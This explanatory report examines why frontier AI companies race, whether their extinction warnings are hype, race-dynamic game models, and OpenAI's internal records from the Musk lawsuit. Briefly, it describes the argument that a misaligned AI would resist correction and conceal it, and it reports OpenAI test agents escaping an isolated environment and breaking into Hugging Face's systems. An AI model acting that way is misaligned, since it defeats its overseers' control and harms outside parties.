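# Why AI is developed so fast, and whether warnings about its dangers are hype

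## What is the dispute about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do mental work, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. The few companies that train the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier AI companies. They are expanding very fast, spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could cause human extinction. People disagree about why the companies are moving so fast. Some think each company fears what would happen if a rival built more advanced AI first, while others think the motives are revenue, market share and personal wealth. People also disagree about whether the warnings are legitimate alarm or science fiction that helps sell the product.

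Four questions tend to run together in these arguments:

- Why do the companies move fast?
- Are the people who warn of catastrophe sincere?
- Do the warnings help the companies?
- Are the warnings true?

The dispute involves several questions that need different kinds of evidence. Private letters and testimony can help show why people acted and whether they meant what they said. Investment, sales and legislation show whether warnings benefit the people who give them. Only facts about AI systems and what people can do with them can help show whether the warnings are true.

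A sincere warning can be wrong. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom (2002) notes in *Existential Risks* that physicists now know this was impossible. Self-interest doesn't show whether a warning is true either. A lock maker profits from warning about burglars, who do exist.

Bostrom also argues that the bomb test was still a risk at the time, because people have to act on their best estimate, and nobody could yet put the probability of disaster at zero. A warning about AI can be sound in the same way if present evidence supports a probability of harm worth acting on, even though nobody yet knows the outcome.

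In the autumn of 2026, two commentators treated whether warnings about AI help to sell it as a separate question from whether they are true. The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that talk of doom helps to sell AI, "intentional or not", but granted that the risks can be real. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepted that the insiders who warn believe what they say, but called the danger a fantasy. Both writers think the warnings help sales, but Seymour needs a separate argument, about how language models work, to show that they are also false.

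### Existential risk and its two usual routes

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would not count, since humanity could eventually recover. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if everyone survived, but most of the argument about AI concerns extinction.

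One usual route is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm they could not otherwise do. The standard example is an engineered disease. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Such an attack could be terrible and still fall far short of extinction, so the existential worry concerns the most extreme attacks.

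The other route is loss of control, which needs no malicious person. The report describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The usual argument is that developers train a model rather than write out its behaviour line by line, so it may come to pursue a goal slightly different from the one they intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction and to hide that it was doing so. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

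That machine is a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, and none exists yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Seymour makes a more basic objection, that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has.

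### Hype, motives and incentives

In this report, hype means claims about a technology that exceed the evidence and benefit the people who make them. Both conditions are necessary, because an exaggeration that helps nobody is only a mistake, and a company can profit from an accurate claim. Someone who calls a warning hype is therefore answering two of the four questions at once, and needs an argument for each. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the related word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology's power and spreads them by presenting them as dangers.

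A motive is a person's own reason for acting, while an incentive is a feature of the situation that rewards some conduct, whatever the person wants. The two can conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives an example. The institute, a nonprofit, had just asked the AI laboratories to halt their largest training runs, and it believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to carry on. If that is right, the labs wanted to be cautious but had an incentive to move fast. Such a situation, in which each developer speeds up because the others might, is called a race dynamic.

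Companies and news organisations also have incentives to publicise warnings about AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists what technology companies stand to gain from talk of existential risk: it makes their products sound powerful, attracts recruits and investment, and gives executives more say over regulation. News organisations gain readers from it. The paper adds that well-meaning academics and campaigners can serve corporate interests unintentionally. An incentive makes a self-serving motive more likely, so suspicion is reasonable, but the incentive is weak evidence about any particular person's motives.

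### Before ChatGPT

The idea that machines might displace their makers is much older than the AI companies. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine cleverer than any human could design an even cleverer one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". An institute devoted to the problem opened in 2000, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide readership in 2014. Butler, Turing and Good had no AI product to sell, so marketing cannot explain where the idea came from, though it might explain some of its later success.

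OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI for the common good, partly because they feared what AI might do. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use. Its success helped start a race between Microsoft and Google to release similar products, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported the following March.

### The two statements of 2023

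By then the first of two public appeals was circulating. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, open to outside audit, to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. It did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on sale.

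The letter asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda or take over all the jobs, whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It does not use the word "extinction". The Philadelphia Inquirer described the graver of these dangers as coming from "the realms of science fiction".

The institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and other experts. Most signatories saw it only when the institute invited them to sign. More than 1,100 people had signed when the news broke on 29 March. Kahn (2023), in *Fortune*, listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp and the heads of two AI firms, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Computing's *1000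 researchers, CEOs* added Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and engineers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported that Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also signed, and that Musk funded and advised the institute. Pranksters added some false names before the institute had proper checks in place. The institute's count later reached 31,810, but the labs did not pause.

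The second appeal, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, kept it short to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. The statement contains no probability, date or mechanism, and no request to any company.

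This time the heads of three leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Russell signed again. Other signatories included Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Bill Gates, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed. It also said that addressing the harm AI was already doing was crucial.

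An executive who agreed to the March letter would have had to stop something, whereas the May sentence committed its signatories to no change in their business. The May signatures could still be sincere, but they are weaker evidence of sincerity than agreement to the March letter would be.

### The renewed alarm of 2026

Concern continued after 2023. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) it was testing had got out of an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Alarm rose sharply in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic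 with a warning about extinction.

All this happened while the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed its plans on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI followed a week later. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put the value of OpenAI, a former nonprofit, at $852 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) noted that investors bought despite public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed its sale to the first half of 2027 and, after investors showed less interest than it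 expected, cut the valuation it seeks from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

### Who is arguing

Safety researchers study how to keep powerful AI under human control, and many of them consider human extinction a serious possibility. Some, like Bengio and Russell, work at universities, while others work at nonprofits or AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

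Some company leaders, such as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, have signed warnings about the dangers of AI but continue to build it. This is the main reason people suspect the warnings are hype. The common defence is that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would build the same systems.

Critics in a third camp care most about harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud, job loss or surveillance. When the extinction statement appeared, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in an interview for Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker's institute wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. During the renewed alarm, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued similarly that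 tales of rogue AI impress investors and that the environmental damage AI companies do is the greater threat.

Investors and executives who reject the warnings also use words like "overhyped", as Jeff Bezos of Amazon did in 2018. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, has compared the technology to a microwave oven.

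Their reasons have little in common with Baker's. The critics of present harms think the companies exaggerate what AI can do, and they want stricter rules for what the companies are doing now. The executives expect AI to be enormously powerful and mostly beneficial, and they tend to think the warnings invite needless regulation. The journalist Cade Metz reported that Zuckerberg urged Musk in 2014 to tone the warnings down, so that lawmakers would not see companies like Facebook as dangerous.

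Many people fit none of these camps neatly. Bristow and colleagues argue that it is a caricature to divide the debate into two hostile sides, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction. They trace much of the quarrel to one disagreement, over how likely uncontrollable AI is, and find that both sides distrust the companies and support many of the same policies. Marcus, who is hard to place in any one camp, signed the pause letter in 2023. During the alarm of September 2026, Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks but dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030, and complained that the constant attention to it had made AI's real harms worse (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026).

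## How could one tell fear of falling behind from commercial ambition?

A company that fears its rivals behaves much like one that wants their customers. Both buy chips, hire researchers from rivals, release products early and shorten pre-release testing. Fear of falling behind means moving fast to avoid losing out if a rival gets there first, while commercial ambition means moving fast to gain revenue, market share, valuation or personal wealth, whatever rivals do. The feared loss may itself be financial, so an executive who talks about money could have either motive.

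Companies' speed in building AI isn't evidence that speed benefits them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake. In the same way, companies may be racing to build AI even though racing is bad for them.

A better way to tell the two motives apart is to ask what a company would do if it could verify that its rivals had slowed down. A company driven by fear of falling behind would have reason to slow down too, because falling behind would be less likely, while one driven by commercial ambition would have reason to carry on, because customers and investors would be easier to win.

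### A two-company example

Suppose two companies sell AI models in the same market. To use invented numbers, half the market is worth 5 to each company, and racing costs a company 3 in extra chips, salaries and mistakes. If both slow down, each keeps its half and gets 5. If both race, they still split the market evenly, but each pays 3 and is left with 2. A company that slows down alone loses its customers and gets 0.

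The value of racing alone depends on the motive. An ambitious company wants its rival's half of the market as well as its own, so it gets 10 minus the cost of 3, or 7. A fearful company only wants to keep its own half, so it gets 5 minus 3, or 2.

| What happens | Value to A if A is ambitious | Value to A if A is fearful |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |
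| A races, B slows down | 7 | 2 |

An ambitious A does better by racing whatever B does: it gets 2 instead of 0 if B races, and 7 instead of 5 if B slows down. If B is ambitious too, both race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 5 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A fearful A also races if B races, but if B slows down, A does too, because it then gets 5 instead of 2. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

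While both companies are racing, an outsider can't tell which game they are in. Psychologists who study these games measure the two temptations to race separately, and *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* (Ng, Au and Lai, 2024) gives the formulas. The "fear" index starts from the loss a player avoids by not being the only one to cooperate, and the "greed" index from what a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the example, the avoided loss is 2 for both companies. Exploiting a cooperative partner would gain the ambitious company 2 but lose the fearful one 3. So the ambitious company has something to fear too, and its chief executive could truthfully say that slowing down alone would ruin it.

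However, the remedies differ. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will slow down. If A is fearful, it expects a payoff of 5*p* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down once *p* is above 40 percent. Inspections or outside evaluators could raise its confidence above that level, and A would then slow down without being forced. If A is ambitious, it still expects 5*p* from slowing down, but 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 2, from racing. Racing is better by 2 at every value of *p*, so A would race even with proof that B has slowed down. Only an enforced limit would work, such as a fine of more than 2 for racing. Inspectors would still have to catch violations, but they would achieve little without the fine.

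Foreign policy experts similarly distinguish between greedy and insecure states. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, while an insecure state raises a harder problem, the security dilemma. Two states that don't want to attack each other can end up in conflict because each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility.

Two companies can end up racing even if both are only afraid of falling behind. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Cooperative players had the payoffs of an assurance game, and the others had those of a prisoner's dilemma. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was cooperative. When that probability was one in three, pairs of cooperative players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time,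 even at stakes that should have suited cooperation. A race between AI companies therefore doesn't prove that any of them is ambitious. One ambitious company can also be enough to start a race, since a fearful company that expects its rival to race will race too.

The test can also mislead in the other direction. A company that carried on after its rivals had stopped might have a motive other than fear or commercial ambition. If its leaders expect AI to cure diseases, for instance, they may think that more people will die with every month of delay.

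### How danger changes the game

The example leaves out the possibility of disaster. Adding it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without changing what the companies want. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes a race to superintelligence in which the first system to arrive decides the outcome for everyone. Let the value of nobody building it be 0, the value of winning be *W*, and the loss from a disaster be *D*. If the probability of disaster is *p*, building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. The threshold is 10 percent if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad.

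How a company responds to its rivals depends on both what its leaders want and how dangerous they think AI is. Ambitious leaders who were sure that their rivals had slowed down would do the same if they took the danger seriously enough, but not if they thought it negligible.

The distinction matters for the argument that companies or countries have no choice but to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The paper rejects that assumption and argues that racing increases various risks, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race.

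### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early mathematical model of an AI race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI, which the authors assume will be very powerful. The model has three main variables:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
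- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

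The model's Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But the cut also adds a probability ε of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions.

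Several of the paper's results follow from this formula. More teams or more enmity make *en* larger, which lowers safety. A higher μ raises safety, because a team gains little from skimping on precautions when skill matters much more.

The authors also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. Setting μ to 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

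| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take chances. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a closer race is more dangerous. More teams usually add to the danger. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk, because a weak team that took chances is less likely to win.

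Enmity in this model can come from fear or ambition. A team may mind a rival's success because the rival would take the profits or because it would use the AI badly, and *e* can be the same in both cases. The teams also can't all stop, since some team always finishes. If no team knows any capability, μ is less than *en*, and every other team takes full precautions, the remaining team still gains by cutting its own, whether it wants the prize or fears a rival's victory. So a company's response to its rivals slowing down helps distinguish fear from ambition only if the slowdown removes the threat that one of them will finish first. A fearful company would have little reason to relax if its rivals were still going to finish, just a few months later.

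### Several companies, several prizes

The assumption of a single winner and a single prize makes sense for a superintelligence that would give its first owner control over everything that followed, but it fits today's market poorly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar models to many of the same customers, and a company that comes second with a new model can still earn money from it. Investors have also valued both Anthropic and OpenAI very highly, which is easier to explain if they expect more than one company to profit, although some may be betting on a single winner.

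In later models, a team can earn something without winning the whole race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race has many rounds. The fastest team in each round earns something, and the winner at the end gets a much larger prize. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and two careful teams that finish together split the final prize. A company in such a race has a reason to hurry for this year's revenue even if it never expects to win the final prize.

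*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a contest to be first in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain how executives can sincerely warn about AI while they build it.

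*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an AI race with no finish line. It studies pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms care only about profit, which they earn continuously. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a lower rate β. Safety work advances at a steady speed, *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety work, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

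Whether firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level cannot both keep to a steady pace, because each would do better by racing. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, a steady pace can last, and unconditional racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, either racing or a steady pace can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

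Fudenberg and Koh consider a case between those limits, with a risk of 0.9. One firm has a small lead, and its rival races no matter what. The leader's future profits are worth 0.3448 on the paper's scale if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. The leader therefore races, for a gain of less than 2 percent, although both firms would do better if both slowed down for good.

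In that middle range, two firms that want only money are playing something close to an assurance game. If a real company slowed down because its rivals had, that would be good evidence that it wasn't determined to race regardless, but it wouldn't show that the company cared about anyone's safety.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the earlier model about the effect of information. A firm that can hide its progress for a time can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, so openness about unreleased systems helps. In the 2013 model, knowledge only intensifies the rivalry because teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other later. AI companies watch and respond to each other for years, so the newer result probably fits them better.

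### Evidence that could separate the motives

Public statements are weak evidence because companies with either motive have reason to make the same ones. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which expresses concern that the last stretch of work on AGI could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A company afraid of falling behind would have reason to write that, but so would a commercially ambitious one, since the sentence is easy to write and makes the company sound responsible.

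A call for regulation could also come from either motive. In the two-company example, even ambitious companies would rather have 5 each under a common limit than 2 each without one. Bueno de Mesquita similarly said in the Harris School article that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, players could cooperate in a first round before the main one. When little was at stake in that round, the cooperative types made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence of a player's type. When the stakes were ten times higher, they made nearly 85 percent. But both types also cooperated less often at high stakes, so strong evidence was rarer.

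A rival's delay comes closest to the test. If one company postpones a model, another might use the time for more testing, or it might bring its own release forward. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that competitors will slow down in response to a credible commitment to go slower. But a company that delays a release because of a technical failure may still be training its next model at full speed, so the other company would be right not to relax, even if fear is what drives it. It also helps to know what the other company had planned before it heard of the delay. Attempts to slow the industry down since 2023 provide some real cases.

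A company's response to binding limits is revealing mainly in its details. If a limit bound only its rival, an ambitious company could race alone and get a payoff of 7, while a fearful one would slow down anyway and take 5. So it matters whether a company accepts inspection of its own unreleased systems and penalties large enough to hurt, or asks for exemptions. How it behaves when it could break the rules unnoticed would be even stronger evidence.

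A company driven by fear of falling behind should ease off when it knows it is well ahead, while one driven by commercial ambition has no such reason to. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, players could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. Players were also more likely to take risks after their rival had, and the rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of their choice.

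These patterns are suggestive at best. The researchers found them in exploratory analysis after the data failed to support the predictions they had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent didn't significantly change how often people chose unsafe development, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete versions of the analysis. Taking risks when behind also fits both motives, since a player who simply wants the prize has to catch up to win it. The motives are even harder to separate in real companies, because a company that appears to be ahead may believe that a rival has something better it hasn't released.

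Private documents can show what a company's leaders believed about their rivals and what they planned to do if those rivals slowed down. They are most useful when the writers didn't expect the public to read them, though even a private letter may be meant to persuade a colleague or an investor. They can also show that people in the same company had different motives. Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but might matter far more to researchers and investors "chasing fame and fortune".

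## What do internal records show about why companies moved fast?

Most of the private documents on this question became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, sued in August 2024, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. His lawyers obtained emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal, and picked out passages that made the defendants look greedy, while OpenAI picked out passages that made Musk look hungry for power. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described many of the exhibits in a January 2026 order, published by FindLaw as *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*. At that stage of the case, the law required her to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

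### OpenAI's fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about setting up an AI laboratory. He had been wondering whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever had all come to share this view by the time they founded OpenAI that December, according to the court order published on FindLaw.

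The email is evidence that fear of falling behind was a motive, because Altman's case for building AI assumed that somebody else would build it. But he was also trying to win over a rich man who already worried about Google, so he had an incentive to stress that argument. Money was also part of the plan from the start. Altman suggested that the researchers get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. A month later he proposed giving them shares in Y Combinator's investments, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built.

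Musk mainly feared Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk how much OpenAI should offer new researchers, and Musk told him to offer more. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote. He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* collects this and other exhibits about Hassabis. Musk may have misjudged him, though even a mistaken fear can start a race. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries.

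The fear raised OpenAI's costs immediately. On the day of its launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later reported that the founding team's salaries had risen from $175,000 to $275,000. OpenAI had no product and no shareholders at the time, so commercial ambition is a poor explanation for this spending.

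Other kinds of ambition are harder to rule out. PC Gamer attributes an undated note to Altman and guesses that it dates from 2016 to 2018. The writer mentions "race dynamics" with Hassabis, concludes "gotta get there first", and adds, "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad." If Altman wrote it, he feared losing the race and also liked the idea of winning it.

### The founders' fear of one another

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that a charity could pay for what they wanted to build. Sutskever explained why in an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so the speed of a laboratory's computers limited what it could discover. Google had far more computers than anyone else. In another line that OpenAI has published, Sutskever estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware.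 On 21 July Musk forwarded a news report about China's plans for AI and suggested that it was "another reason to change course", and Brockman agreed completely.

The founders began to plan a for-profit company and quarrelled over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded Musk that he was afraid Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that OpenAI shouldn't adopt a structure that would let Musk create one. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

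Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. At the trial in 2026, Altman recalled an earlier exchange about what would happen to Musk's control when Musk died. Musk had said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Sutskever and Brockman put OpenAI's largest source of money at risk by sending that email, which makes it better evidence than a mission statement. Their fear of one person controlling AGI is hard to dismiss as mere talk. But in the same email they admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" guide their decisions, and had therefore failed to challenge Musk about control earlier. Refusing his terms also protected their own influence and shares.

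### Brockman's journal

In a private note that the court order dates to September 2017, Brockman called the negotiations "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". This is the clearest evidence in the OpenAI records of a desire for personal wealth, although Brockman was also worrying about Musk's control in the same passage.

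Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about the entry in court on 4 May 2026. Brockman answered that he had meant a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. He agreed that he had paid nothing for his stake in OpenAI and that it was now worth close to $30 billion. Molo asked whether Brockman had given the extra $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and he eventually conceded that he had not. Brockman argued that the nonprofit had done well too, since its stake was worth as much as $200 billion and it could do a lot of good with the money.

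The best-known remarks about the nonprofit commitment date from 6 November 2017. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman as writing that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The lawyers also quoted him as writing that the two could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer extracts from Brockman's journal. It says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for some time. On this reading, Brockman was giving a reason not to make a promise he might break. The next lines fit that explanation, since he planned a more honest statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. In the same entry, he wrote that it would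 be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk.

The longer extracts don't clear Brockman completely. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him. OpenAI maintains that Musk and his staff knew what the two men preferred. But in September Altman and Brockman had told Musk's side that they were happy to carry on as a nonprofit. A few days after the November meeting, Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Gonzalez Rogers concluded that his notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, which was enough for her to let the claim go forward.

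All this concerns OpenAI's legal structure and ownership, but one line of the journal is about speed. Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". But he expected to need far more later, and told Musk that OpenAI would eventually have to raise $10 billion. So the argument that only a for-profit company could keep up with Google was based on a forecast, and the founders were interested in shares before a shortage of money had begun to slow them down.

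### "Billions per year immediately"

Musk made the same forecast more dramatically. On 31 January 2018 he saw figures showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. He told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for research with sales of self-driving cars. Musk forwarded the suggestion to Brockman and Sutskever, calling it the only plan with any hope of matching Google. They didn't adopt it, and he left OpenAI's board on 20 February.

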